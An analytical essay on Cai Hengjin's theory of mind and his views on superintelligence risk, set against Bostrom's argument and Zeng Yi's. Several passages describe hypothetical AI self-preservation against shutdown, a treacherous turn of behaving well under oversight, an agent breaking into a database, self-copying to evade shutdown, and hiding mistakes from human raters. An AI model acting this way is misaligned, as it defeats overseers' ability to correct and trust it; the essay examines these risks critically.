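# Cai Hengjin on the risks of superintelligence

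## Who is Cai Hengjin, and what does he think a mind is?

Cai Hengjin (蔡恒进) is a professor of management science and software engineering in the School of Computer Science at Wuhan University. He writes about consciousness, machine intelligence and the future of people who live alongside it. He came to these subjects after a doctorate in space physics at the University of Alaska Fairbanks. He is also deputy head of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence's committee on mind computing.

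His co-author on the theory of mind is Tianqi Cai, who teaches at the Hubei Institute of Fine Arts and works on blockchain, language processing and conscious AI systems. *Cai and Cai's Canxian* briefly summarizes their theory in English. It is an entry in *Landscape of Consciousness*, Closer To Truth's catalogue of theories of consciousness, which follows a taxonomy by Robert Lawrence Kuhn. The wording is mostly a summarizer's, but both Cais verified the entry on 12 September 2025. It describes the theory as it stood then, after some thirty years of work.

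Cai's affiliations have changed over the years. *蔡恒进：区块链携手 AI共除防疫堵点* (2020), the Shanghai newspaper 文汇报's write-up of his lecture on blockchain and epidemic control, lists him at Wuhan University's International School of Software and as executive dean of the Zall research institute. In 2023, Communications Today listed him at Wuhan University's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, and the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive listed him at the university's School of Computer Science.

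The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, uses a different term for each field: philosophy has an "existential problem", social science an "ontological risk" and science a "catastrophic risk".

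Bostrom's definition concerns performance, so a system could satisfy it without having an inner life. Cai starts with a more basic question, which is what a mind must do to the world before it has anything to think about.

### Cognitive canxians

Cai and Cai describe the physical world as a continuous spread of events in space and time, where causes act only locally. Nothing in it comes already marked off as an object. A bottle, for example, is physically some glass that cools overnight, picks up scratches, warms in a hand and one day breaks. A mind ignores nearly all of these changes and treats the whole run of events as one thing, the same bottle on Monday and on Friday. It then groups that bottle with thousands of others that differ in size, colour and history.

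Cai and Cai call the resulting unit a cognitive canxian (认知坎陷, pronounced "can-shian"). They define it as a creative, non-linear editing of four-dimensional spacetime by a cognitive subject. Their examples also include "horse" and "flight", so a canxian can pick out a process as well as a thing. They compare making one to the philosopher Edmund Husserl's epoché, a deliberate suspension of everyday belief about the world in order to examine how things appear. The comparison is loose, because Husserl was describing a discipline for philosophers, while Cai and Cai mean something that thinking creatures do all the time.

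The editing gives the organism some freedom. An animal without concepts can only respond to what is affecting it now, but a person with the concept "bottle" can plan around a bottle in another room, or one that nobody has made yet. This seems to be what the Cais mean when they call consciousness "non-local". A concept connects events far apart in space and time, without any faster-than-light influence.

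A canxian is viable only if other minds can understand and use it. This requirement extends the theory from individual minds to culture, because a canxian that passes between people can outlast any one of them. Closer To Truth gives the example of a historical site, whose cultural meaning can last longer and influence more people than its physical remains.

### The Self, and what intelligence does

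If a subject makes every canxian, something has to make the first one. Cai and Cai answer that the first canxian is the Self, and that it begins with life. A single-celled organism has a membrane, which separates an inside from an outside, or "me" from "not-me". That boundary is real and physical, and it exists before any thinking does. The Cais present it as a foundation for Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". They also contrast their view with Daniel Dennett's, which they read as treating the self as a kind of functional illusion.

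The membrane helps avoid circularity, since the boundary exists without anyone having to draw it. It is less clear how a boundary becomes a subject. A soap bubble also has an inside and an outside, but no one thinks it has the beginnings of a self. Presumably a cell is different because it works to keep its boundary intact, but the entry doesn't explain that step, and a good deal depends on it.

Building on their account of the Self, Cai and Cai define intelligence as causation re-engineering, which means discovering, processing and using cognitive canxians to build new causal pathways. For example, a thirsty person cannot track the physics of her throat, the tap and the water pipe, so she works with a much shorter causal chain (glass, tap, drink) directed at a goal. Cai and Cai call this substitute "psychological causality" and count science and art among its products.

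They offer the same idea as an answer to David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that nobody ever observes a necessary connection between cause and effect. They reply that minds create the connection, because creatures that act on it survive better. This is a plausible account of why people believe in causes, and it is close to Hume's own appeal to habit. It does less to solve the problem of induction, which asks what reason anyone has to expect the future to resemble the past, because the fact that a habit has helped survival so far is itself a fact about the past.

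The Cais argue that even causality is a canxian, which living things built up over a long history and which might have turned out differently. They disagree with Immanuel Kant, who held that the mind brings the category of causality to experience.

### Chopstick etiquette

Cai and Cai class their theory as non-reductive physicalism. They hold that only physical processes exist fundamentally, but that the realm of canxians has its own causal powers and can act on the matter that composes it. They give chopstick etiquette as an example.

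Diners in China learn not to plant chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, because the sight recalls incense burned for the dead. A diner's hand could easily make the movement, but she avoids it because of an idea she shares with everyone else at the table, which she got from other people and will pass on to her children. This idea is a canxian. It has no mass or location, yet it determines which of the many possible contractions in her forearm takes place. Across a population, people with different hands and nervous systems show a common pattern of movement that a list of muscle fibres would not explain.

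Critics of non-reductive physicalism, above all Jaegwon Kim, object to cases like this one that each contraction has a sufficient physical cause in the nerve signal before it, and that signal has one in the brain. If the physical chain is complete, the etiquette seems to add no further cause unless it is itself some pattern in the brain, in which case the theory is reductive after all. The chopstick case shows that we can't explain the diner's behaviour without etiquette, but it doesn't settle whether etiquette is also an extra cause.

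### Where the word comes from

The two characters of 坎陷 suggest a pit and sinking into it. Cai and Cai take the word from Mou Zongsan, a modern Neo-Confucian philosopher who wrote of 良知坎陷. Closer To Truth translates this phrase as "Conscience Trap", while English-language writers on Mou more often say "self-negation". In Mou's philosophy, the moral mind deliberately steps down from direct moral insight and takes the ordinary position of a knower facing objects, because science and democratic politics need people in that position.

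Cai drops the moral element but seems to keep the structure, in which something whole gives way to something bounded and the loss makes knowledge possible. He first called the unit a "cognitive attractor" in English. In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a system settles into from many different starting points, which fits the way many different bottles all end up as "bottle". The term fits poorly in another respect, because a subject makes a canxian, whereas an attractor belongs to a system's equations whether or not anyone is thinking. The Cais now leave the word untranslated, as "cognitive canxian".

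### Life, Life+ and Life++

Cai divides the history of mind into three stages. Life is biological evolution, Life+ is human civilization, and Life++ is human-machine symbiosis. These stages fit the order of his theory, although the match is a reconstruction. Evolution supplies the membrane and so the first Self. Civilization accumulates once canxians can pass from one mind to another. In the third stage, machines join the exchange.

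Cai's 2020 lecture gives some idea of what joining might involve, though neither "canxian" nor "Life++" appears in the printed text. He discussed emergencies, such as the first weeks of an epidemic, when the signs are scattered and hard to compute with, and true and false reports arrive together. He argued that neither people nor AI can respond well alone, and proposed a blockchain (a shared ledger that no participant can secretly rewrite) with both humans and machines as nodes. The nodes earn tokens through good conduct in ordinary times and vote with them in a crisis. This prevents powerful computers from bypassing the people, and human subjectivity from wholly overriding what the machines detect.

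He illustrated this with the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. Faulty sensor data indicated that the nose was too high when the aircraft was not stalling, and the software forced the nose down. Cai said the disasters would very probably not have happened if other sensors and the pilots had shared in the decision.

Tokens are also somewhat like canxian. According to 文汇报's report of the lecture, Cai traced them back to the clay counters people used before writing. He described a token as basically a symbol that stands for rights and interests and lets different parties reach agreement quickly. This is close to a condition he and Tianqi Cai later set, that a canxian is viable only if other minds can pick it up and use it.

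### Felt experience

Philosophers use the word "qualia" for the felt side of mental life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* gives the examples of feeling a sharp pain in the finger and seeing bright purple, and notes that philosophers disagree about which mental states have qualia and how qualia relate to the physical world. In a 2025 preprint, *Qualia as an Embodied Meaning Interface*, Cai and Cai treat qualia as a solution to an engineering problem. They argue that a complex animal's nervous, immune and hormonal systems work differently but must act together in an emergency, so the body needs a signal that carries little detail and takes priority over everything else. Pain, on this account, compresses a lot of information about damaged tissue into one message, roughly "avoid this".

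The problem with this account is that it describes a function without mentioning feeling. In *Feeling, Causing and Explaining*, a dialogue with ChatGPT, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asks what organisms can do with sentience that they could not do without it. A hospital fire alarm also compresses many readings of smoke and heat into one crude signal that overrides other activity, and each ward responds in its own way, yet the alarm system feels no pain. If a signal can coordinate a body without being felt, then the need for coordination explains why the signal exists but not why it is felt.

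The entry contains no reply to critics, but its account of qualia could be used to write one. Cai and Cai say that a quale is a "dynamic resonance mode", a pattern of activity that an input sets off across an individual's whole network of canxians. Because each network grows out of one body's history, the same injury produces a different pattern in each person, and no one else can reproduce it. They add that qualia are the "texture" of prediction error, the mismatch between what the system expected and what it received, broadcast through the body strongly enough to compel action.

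This might explain why one person's pain differs from another's, but not why either person feels pain at all. Two alarm systems with different repair histories would also respond differently to the same smoke, presumably without feeling anything.

The appeal to evolution cannot close the gap either. In *How to Live in the Moment*, De Weerd and Dung (2025) examine how far evolutionary considerations can confirm or refute hypotheses about the origin, nature and function of consciousness, and argue against what they call "evolution-first" approaches. A worry of this kind applies to the Cais' account, because the survival value of a fast warning signal is evidence about feeling only for someone who already accepts that the feeling and the signal are the same thing.

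### Could a machine have a Self?

The Closer To Truth entry does not address whether a machine can have a Self, and the theory is compatible with either answer. If the Self has to begin with a boundary that a living thing maintains, a program running in a data centre does not obviously have one. Its concepts would also come from the people who formed them. But the entry describes the membrane as only the "initial" carrier of the Self, so later carriers could be made of something else. Tianqi Cai's interest in conscious AI suggests that at least one of the two authors takes the possibility seriously.

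Chinese philosophers were arguing about this before large language models arrived. Jiang (2019), in *A Conceptual Analysis of the Distinction between Artificial Intelligence and Self-Consciousness*, argued that the debate had the wrong focus and should first separate the concepts of intelligence and consciousness. Cai's definitions link the two again, because intelligence works with canxians and only a subject can make a canxian. Strictly applied, these definitions would mean that a machine with no Self can rearrange human concepts, perhaps better than any human, but cannot create a new one.

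In the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* in 2023, Cai said that people could not simply pray that a stronger AI would keep its "compassion for us humans", and that they should use the time left to "coach it to be good". He was describing more than a tool. The system he had in mind has something like a character, which can turn out well or badly depending on how people raise it, though it need not have a Self.

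## Before ChatGPT, did Cai think superintelligence would endanger humanity?

Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Cai was already worried about machines acting without people. It is much less clear whether he expected a superintelligence to endanger humanity. The voting scheme in his 2020 lecture was partly meant to keep computers from overruling people, but his aircraft example, the Boeing 737 MAX, involved very simple software.

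Cai's worry there was about who makes the final decisions, and someone could share it without believing that machines will ever outthink people. A firm answer would have to come from the books and papers he wrote in Chinese during those years.

It is just as uncertain whether he had Nick Bostrom's argument in mind. The 2025 Closer To Truth entry on Cai's theory contrasts it with Dennett, Hume and Kant but doesn't mention Bostrom. Still, Bostrom had made the best-known case for the danger several years before the lecture, and Cai's theory of mind is directly relevant to it.

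### Bostrom's argument

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares humanity's position to that of gorillas. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their fate depends more on us than on them because we have better brains. If machines surpass us in general intelligence, our fate could depend on them in the same way. The comparison explains why power would shift to the machines, but it doesn't show that they would use it badly, since some people use their power over gorillas to protect them.

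To show that a powerful superintelligence would be dangerous, Bostrom needs an account of what it would want. He had already given one, based on two claims, in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012).

He calls one of them the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a commentary on the book, supplies roughly this definition because Bostrom seems never to give one himself. He uses "intelligence" in a fairly narrow sense, to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could be extremely skilled in this sense and have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal.

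The machine in this example could only find counting sand pointless by the standard of something else it wanted, and it doesn't want anything else. Hume said much the same about people, arguing that they cannot work out what to want by reason alone. People tend to resist the example because they expect a clever being to notice that the counting is pointless.

A critic might reply that some truths move anyone who understands them, so perhaps a mind that fully grasped why cruelty is wrong would lose its taste for it. Bostrom doesn't have to deny this. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* explains that he appeals to the possibility of programming a machine with stable, overwhelming final goals. Such a machine might feel some pull from morality but go on counting because its final goals pull harder. The commentary stresses that Bostrom says only that a machine *could* be like this. The orthogonality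 thesis is about which minds are possible, not how likely people are to build them.

Bostrom's other claim is instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals, Bostrom argues, would pursue similar intermediate goals, provided they were intelligent enough to see the use of them. The sand counter shows how this works:

- It cannot count if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to keep itself running.
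- If someone rewrote its goal, the counting would stop, so it has a reason to protect the goal as well.
- Better reasoning and better technology would make the count faster and more accurate.
- More energy and materials would let it build more sensors and check its total again, and there is always some tiny chance that the total is wrong.

A machine with an ordinary goal and enough foresight will try to preserve itself and gain power, even if nobody programmed it to. The IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, points out that this makes superintelligent machines slightly more predictable. We may be able to guess that a machine will seek electricity even if we don't know its ultimate goal.

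A machine that seeks resources is dangerous only if nobody can stop it, so Bostrom next considers how quickly superintelligence might develop. He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. If a machine went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days, no rival project would have time to catch up, and the first superintelligence might gain such a lead. If this took decades, several systems would probably reach superintelligence at about the same time and could check one another.

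There is no clear historical case of such a lead. The nearest is the American monopoly on atomic bombs in the late 1940s, and it is doubtful that even that would have been enough. The United States had only a few bombs at first, and the Soviet Union had just survived losing a very large part of its territory. Bostrom could fairly answer that a superintelligence would have advantages no government has ever had, but the argument then depends on how large and how sudden those advantages are.

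Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, sets out the argument premise by premise. Its conclusion is that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion, which is itself a serious possibility. One premise is that an early superintelligence would have the means to bring any resources on earth, including people, under its control. The orthogonality thesis implies that nothing guarantees it would care about those people. Because instrumental convergence would give it a use for the land, energy and matter they depend on, it could harm them without hating them.

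Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in the journal *Futures*, divides it into three parts that follow its subtitle, "Paths, Dangers, Strategies". The last part covers how people might avoid the catastrophe, so Bostrom is using "default" to mean what he thinks would happen if they did too little.

The weakest step seems to be the move from possible goals to likely ones, since a machine that counts sand could exist without being likely to. Bostrom argues that simple goals such as counting are easier to program than human values such as justice, which nobody knows how to write in code. That was reasonable in 2014 for machines whose makers would write their goals by hand. It applies less to a machine that learns its goals from a mass of human examples, though its makers then have the new problem of finding out what it learned.

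### Testing Cai's theory against the argument

The Closer To Truth entry doesn't mention superintelligence, so any conflict between Cai's theory and Bostrom's argument is an inference. That inference also relies on the theory as it stood in September 2025, and Cai may have held a different version before 2022.

These ideas most obviously count against the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence works with canxians, and canxians go back to a Self that began with the first cells, then needs came before intelligence. A cell already had something to lose, and concepts arose later because they helped creatures get what they needed. The concept "bottle", for example, is useful to someone who drinks. A mind that wanted only to count sand would then be very odd, because the history that gave it the concepts of sand and number should also have given it other things to care about.

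Bostrom can reply that this account describes how minds arose on Earth, while he is talking about minds that someone could build. Birds fly with feathers, but engineers built aircraft without them. If intelligence has so far always come with a creature's needs, that may only show that evolution had no other way to make it.

A system that predicts and plans better than people can outmanoeuvre them without feeling anything. This holds even if Cai insists that a machine without a Self isn't really intelligent, which may be correct by his definition. A chess program protects its king without caring about it, and a sand counter could likewise resist being switched off without any sense of a self that is about to end.

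A Self with a long history is also not enough to make an intelligence kind or safe for its neighbours. People and gorillas share almost all of their evolutionary past, back to the same early cells, but people have still cut down the gorillas' forests.

A Self might even make matters worse. Bostrom's sand counter wants to survive only so that the counting gets done. If it learned that a better machine would take over the job, it wouldn't object to being scrapped. But a creature whose Self began with keeping its own boundary intact wants to survive for its own sake. If people ever built a machine with that kind of Self, they couldn't persuade it to give up self-preservation by showing that its work would go on without it. Taken this way, Cai's theory implies a danger that Bostrom's argument doesn't rely on.

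### The best reply open to Cai

Cai's argument would be stronger if he claimed that strange goals are unlikely rather than impossible. Bostrom leaves room for this, since he accepts that people might be able to predict a machine's motives if it inherited them. His example is a detailed computer copy of a human brain, which might keep the wishes of the person it came from. Cai could extend the point to any machine that learns its concepts from people. On his theory, concepts carry the purposes of those who made them, so a machine that absorbed the whole human stock of canxians would also absorb many human purposes.

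This seems to me the strongest point in Cai's favor, and it addresses the part of Bostrom's argument that most needs support. Bostrom's conclusion is about what is likely to happen by default, and a machine shaped by human meanings is less likely to end up with a goal like counting sand.

But understanding a purpose is very different from sharing it. A con man understands trust very well and uses that understanding to cheat people. Cai's own example of chopstick etiquette has the same problem. The diner knows the rule, but she is also part of the group and cares what the others think of her. A machine could know the rule as well as she does and have no reason to follow it. Human purposes also include conquest and revenge, so a machine that came to share human purposes might share those too.

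Cai has another reply, about the machine's power instead of its goals. If a machine without a Self can only rearrange human concepts, it might fail when it met something truly new, and Betz's premise about controlling every resource on earth would look too strong. I don't find this very convincing. Humans already have the concepts of a bank transfer, a forged order and a virus, and a machine could do terrible harm by combining them well. It is also hard to distinguish rearranging old concepts from making a new one. If a machine produced a useful idea that nobody had had before, Cai would have to say either that the idea was not new or that the machine had a Self after all.

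In 2020, Cai proposed a scheme in which machines earn votes through good conduct. Bostrom's book contains a warning that applies almost exactly to this scheme, which he calls the treacherous turn. A machine with hostile goals has every reason to behave well while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down, and under Cai's scheme it would collect votes during that time. Once it is strong enough to win, it has no reason to go on behaving well.

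The scheme could still work against machines that are merely faulty, like the software on the 737 MAX, or against several machines with different aims if none could overpower the rest. It would not restrain a machine with a decisive advantage, which could ignore the vote. This suggests that in 2020 Cai was thinking mainly about machines that people could still outvote.

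## Since ChatGPT, which dangers does Cai accept, and what controls does he propose?

By the spring of 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release, Cai was worried that people might soon be unable to outvote machines. In the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), thousands of people asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories didn't agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

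### Two interviews after the pause letter

Cai gave two interviews soon after the letter, and he sounds much more alarmed in one than in the other. He spoke to the South China Morning Post on a Sunday, almost certainly 2 April, since *Halting AI* (Das, 2023) reworked the newspaper's article for the Indian news site Firstpost on 5 April. Cai said AI was progressing so fast that "we only have a couple of years", not the decades or even centuries some people had expected. A fuller copy of the article, Communications Today's *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race*, also reports his view that ChatGPT had demolished the argument that AI would never outsmart people.

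It is unclear whether he expected superintelligence to arrive when the couple of years ended, or only systems much stronger than people were ready for.

Cai is calmer in the Coinlive interview. He calls the rapid development of AI inevitable and asks for more scrutiny of it. He doesn't want a few companies or individuals to decide its course. He calls on governments and academic institutions to strengthen regulation and research and set stricter standards. He also says AI is not the enemy of humanity and could become its partner.

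This interview is weaker evidence than the newspaper's. The page is undated and mostly paraphrase, and its opening sentence has a gap where the interviewer's name should be. It seems to be the only version, with no Chinese original. The page ends with a profile of the Asia Academy of Digital Economics, a Singapore body that promotes digital technology and has Cai on its science committee, so the publisher may have influenced the interview's hopeful tone.

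Some of the wording is also so general that it may not be Cai's. According to Coinlive, Cai asked for "safe, reasonable, and ethical" development. Zhang Yizhe, a computer scientist in Nanjing who signed the letter, used almost the same words in the South China Morning Post, though such language may have been common in April 2023. The detailed proposals on the Coinlive page are more likely to be Cai's own, because they fit his other work.

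It is unclear whether Cai supported the pause. Coinlive reports neither support nor rejection. The South China Morning Post placed him among Chinese experts who backed it and wrote that "many other Chinese signatories" shared his concerns, which implies that he had signed. But none of his quoted remarks mentions a pause. Someone who thinks rapid development is inevitable has little reason to expect a pause to hold, although he might still sign to make a point. Zhang signed despite disagreeing with parts of the letter.

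Das suspected an ulterior motive behind Chinese support for a pause. China lacked the most advanced chips, so a halt at GPT-4 would have given its companies time to catch up. That may explain why a government or a company would want a pause, but it doesn't show why Cai was worried.

### The dangers he named

In these interviews, Cai worries most about a strong AI with a bad character. He already recognized that learning from people doesn't make a machine safe. ChatGPT had learned entirely from human language, he pointed out, so nobody could count on it to inherit only the good in people. Bostrom's sand counter is dangerous because its goal is alien to us, whereas Cai feared a machine that is too much like us.

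Cai also named more ordinary dangers. A self-driving car can crash, and an AI system that acts for a person can be faulty, or its owner can use it maliciously. A handful of companies or individuals could end up deciding how AI develops. The Future of Life Institute also objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders".

Cai doesn't say in either interview that whoever owns the best models will own most of the world's thinking, though he may well believe it, and that last complaint could easily be read that way. He also doesn't mention human extinction, mass unemployment or machine-made propaganda. The pause letter raised the last two directly, along with the question of whether people should build minds that might replace them.

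### Tools and avatars

Cai proposes a graded scheme with three levels: AI as a tool, AI as a person's avatar, and the metaverse, where superintelligence comes about. A tool is an ordinary industrial product. Its producer and user each carry some responsibility, and some risk remains even when both are careful. Cai would let the market pass these burdens to specialists. In his example, insurance companies take on the responsibility for accidents involving fully autonomous cars.

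An avatar acts on behalf of a human subject, who bears vicarious liability for it. Vicarious liability makes one party legally responsible for another's wrongdoing, as when an employer pays for a crash that a delivery driver caused at work. A legitimate avatar would have to pass tests, and someone would pay a fee for it to become a quasi-legal person. The ultimate punishment for a malicious or faulty avatar would be the loss of that status.

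Cai seems to distinguish avatars from tools by whether the system acts in somebody's name, as an avatar could by signing for a loan. How independently the system acts apparently doesn't decide the matter, because he classes even a fully autonomous car as a tool.

Suppose a tea merchant in Wuhan uses a program to prepare her payments. A bug doubles an invoice, she approves it, and she loses 300,000 yuan. Because the program is a tool, its producer should pay if the program was defective. If she ignored a clear warning, she should bear at least part of the loss. If nobody was at fault, her insurer could cover it.

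Now suppose she has an avatar that negotiates and signs contracts for her. One night it sells the same consignment to two buyers, and one of them loses 300,000 yuan. The merchant was asleep and never asked for this, but she has to pay. The buyer doesn't need to know how the avatar reached its decision, which might be impossible to find out anyway. The authorities could then cancel the avatar's status so no one would accept its signature again. The rule also gives the merchant a reason to choose a careful avatar and limit what it can sign.

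It is less obvious why the avatar needs to be any kind of legal person. A company is a legal person partly so that its owners don't have to pay its debts, but under Cai's scheme the human does pay. The avatar's status seems closer to a driving licence. The scheme would work better if the status were only a licence and didn't let the avatar own money. Otherwise the merchant might argue that the avatar should pay first, and if its account were empty, the buyer would get nothing.

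A more important limit of insurance is that premiums set for occasional mistakes wouldn't cover all the avatars failing at once. If one avatar in a thousand makes this mistake each year, an insurer needs about 300 yuan a year from each merchant to cover the claims. With 100,000 customers, it collects 30 million yuan, enough for the hundred mistakes it expects. But if all the avatars run on the same model, one flaw could make every one of them sell its stock twice on the same night. The claims would come to 30 billion yuan, a thousand times what the insurer collected.

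Insurers can cover human drivers because one driver's mistake doesn't usually make the others crash. Cars in a fleet with identical software can all make the same mistake, so insurance is already a problem for Cai's own example of a tool.

### A break-in kept secret

The scheme works less well when a harm stays hidden. Suppose an AI company's agent breaks into a government health database while doing another job. It does little damage, and the company tells nobody for three months.

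Cai doesn't discuss a case like this in either interview, but his scheme would settle part of it. If the agent counts as the company's avatar, the company would be vicariously liable for the break-in, even if it never told the agent to break in. That is an advantage, since otherwise a company could profit from what its agents do well and avoid responsibility for the harm they cause.

The answer would be less satisfying if an agent like this were working for a customer. A small firm that had asked for routine research would be liable for a break-in that only the developer could have prevented. The law could divide the liability between them, but Cai's idea of one human subject behind each avatar includes no rule for doing so.

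Even if the company were liable, the damages would probably be small, because the agent did little harm. The three months of silence would cost the company little more. Victims can't sue over a breach they haven't heard of, so liability alone gives the responsible party a reason to keep quiet. A government therefore needs to require companies to report incidents by a deadline, and to penalize them for missing it even when no one was hurt. The Future of Life Institute had asked for outside audits and for regulators to oversee and track highly capable systems. These measures are closer to what is needed in such a case, because they don't depend on a victim coming forward.

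Taking away the agent's status would also do little if the developer could start an identical copy. The penalty would have to apply to the underlying model, or to the person who keeps registering new avatars. The shared ledger from Cai's 2020 lecture could help, since a public record of avatars would show which ones ran on the same model. Combining the ledger with the penalty is a reconstruction, though, and Cai may not have intended it.

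Some harms are too large for anyone to compensate. A company can't pay more than it owns, so liability gives it no further financial reason to guard against damage beyond that amount. After human extinction, nobody would be left to bring a claim. Liability can still discourage the smaller accidents that come before a large one, and this may be its main value against existential risk.

The scheme works least well against an AI that doesn't want to lose its status. An avatar without legal status couldn't sign a valid contract, but it could still break into a database, copy itself to another computer or use a stolen password until someone shut it down. By Bostrom's argument, such a system has a reason to avoid being shut down, and the same reason would lead it to behave well during Cai's tests.

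### The "super-brain"

Cai expects superintelligence to come about in the metaverse. He calls the material world the universe, and the metaverse is the world of consciousness above it, which people extend into digital space. This is broader than what most people meant by the word in 2023, which was shared virtual worlds entered through a headset or a screen. People's avatars will be nodes in the metaverse, alongside others that compute, store data and sense their surroundings. According to Coinlive, all of these nodes will evolve together into a "super-brain" in near-Earth space, the region around the planet where satellites orbit. The term comes from Cai's old field, space physics, but it's unclear why he puts the brain there.

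In this picture, superintelligence is a network that includes people, much like the symbiosis he calls Life++. Bostrom's 2014 book allows for something similar under the name of collective superintelligence. This may explain why Cai told one interviewer that only a couple of years were left and another that AI was not the enemy. If people are part of the super-brain, they have less reason to see it as an opponent. This view also fits his advice to the South China Morning Post that people should evolve with AI "side by side in the metaverse".

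However, being part of a system doesn't give people control over it. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading moved too fast for most of the people in the market to respond. Human nodes in a super-brain could be just as unable to respond, with more at stake than their savings.

Cai's scheme, as Coinlive reports it, has rules for self-driving cars and for avatars that sign contracts, but none for the superintelligence itself. Even if every avatar has passed its tests and has a person who answers for it, which Cai might say is enough, the avatars could each behave sensibly and still produce a disaster together. In a bank run, each depositor has a good reason to withdraw her money, and the bank fails because they all do. If the super-brain failed in a similar way, it would be hard to find the avatar responsible,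 and so the person who should pay.

### Zeng Yi's case for slowing down

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, shares much of Cai's worry but would respond to it differently. He signed the pause letter. In a May 2023 interview with 文汇报 (Shen, 2023), he said that generative AI was developing so fast that a potential risk could become a real one within weeks. He complained that companies were all building large models but few explained how they would prevent harm. He thought a six-month pause was necessary but not long enough. He also considered the threat from AI as important as climate change, and thought it might be more urgent.

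Zeng made a fuller case in *Superintelligence development* (China Daily, 13 February 2026). He fears that a superintelligence could turn out "super-malevolent", and that its abilities could make even a small mismatch between its goals and human values catastrophic. He therefore thinks safety should come first, and that developers shouldn't lower their guardrails to protect a model's performance. He wants an effective international institution to coordinate this, and would rather slow down than hurry into something irreversible. Cai also wants stricter standards, but he takes the speed of development as given and looks for ways to live with it.

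Cai and Zeng are closer on what a safe superintelligence would be like. Cai wants people to coach AI to be good, and Zeng hopes it will develop its own empathy and altruism instead of merely obeying outside rules. But Zeng expects one of the main coaching methods now in use, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to fail with a superintelligence. In this method, people rate a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. His doubt is reasonable, because people can correct only the mistakes they notice, and a far cleverer AI could learn to hide its mistakes. Zeng's hope has a similar weakness, because people would still need a way to tell real empathy from a good imitation.

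The two men's statements are nearly three years apart, so Cai may have since moved closer to Zeng's view or further from it. Cai's latest dated statement on the danger appears to be the April 2023 interview. The September 2025 Closer To Truth entry doesn't mention AI risk or how to govern it.
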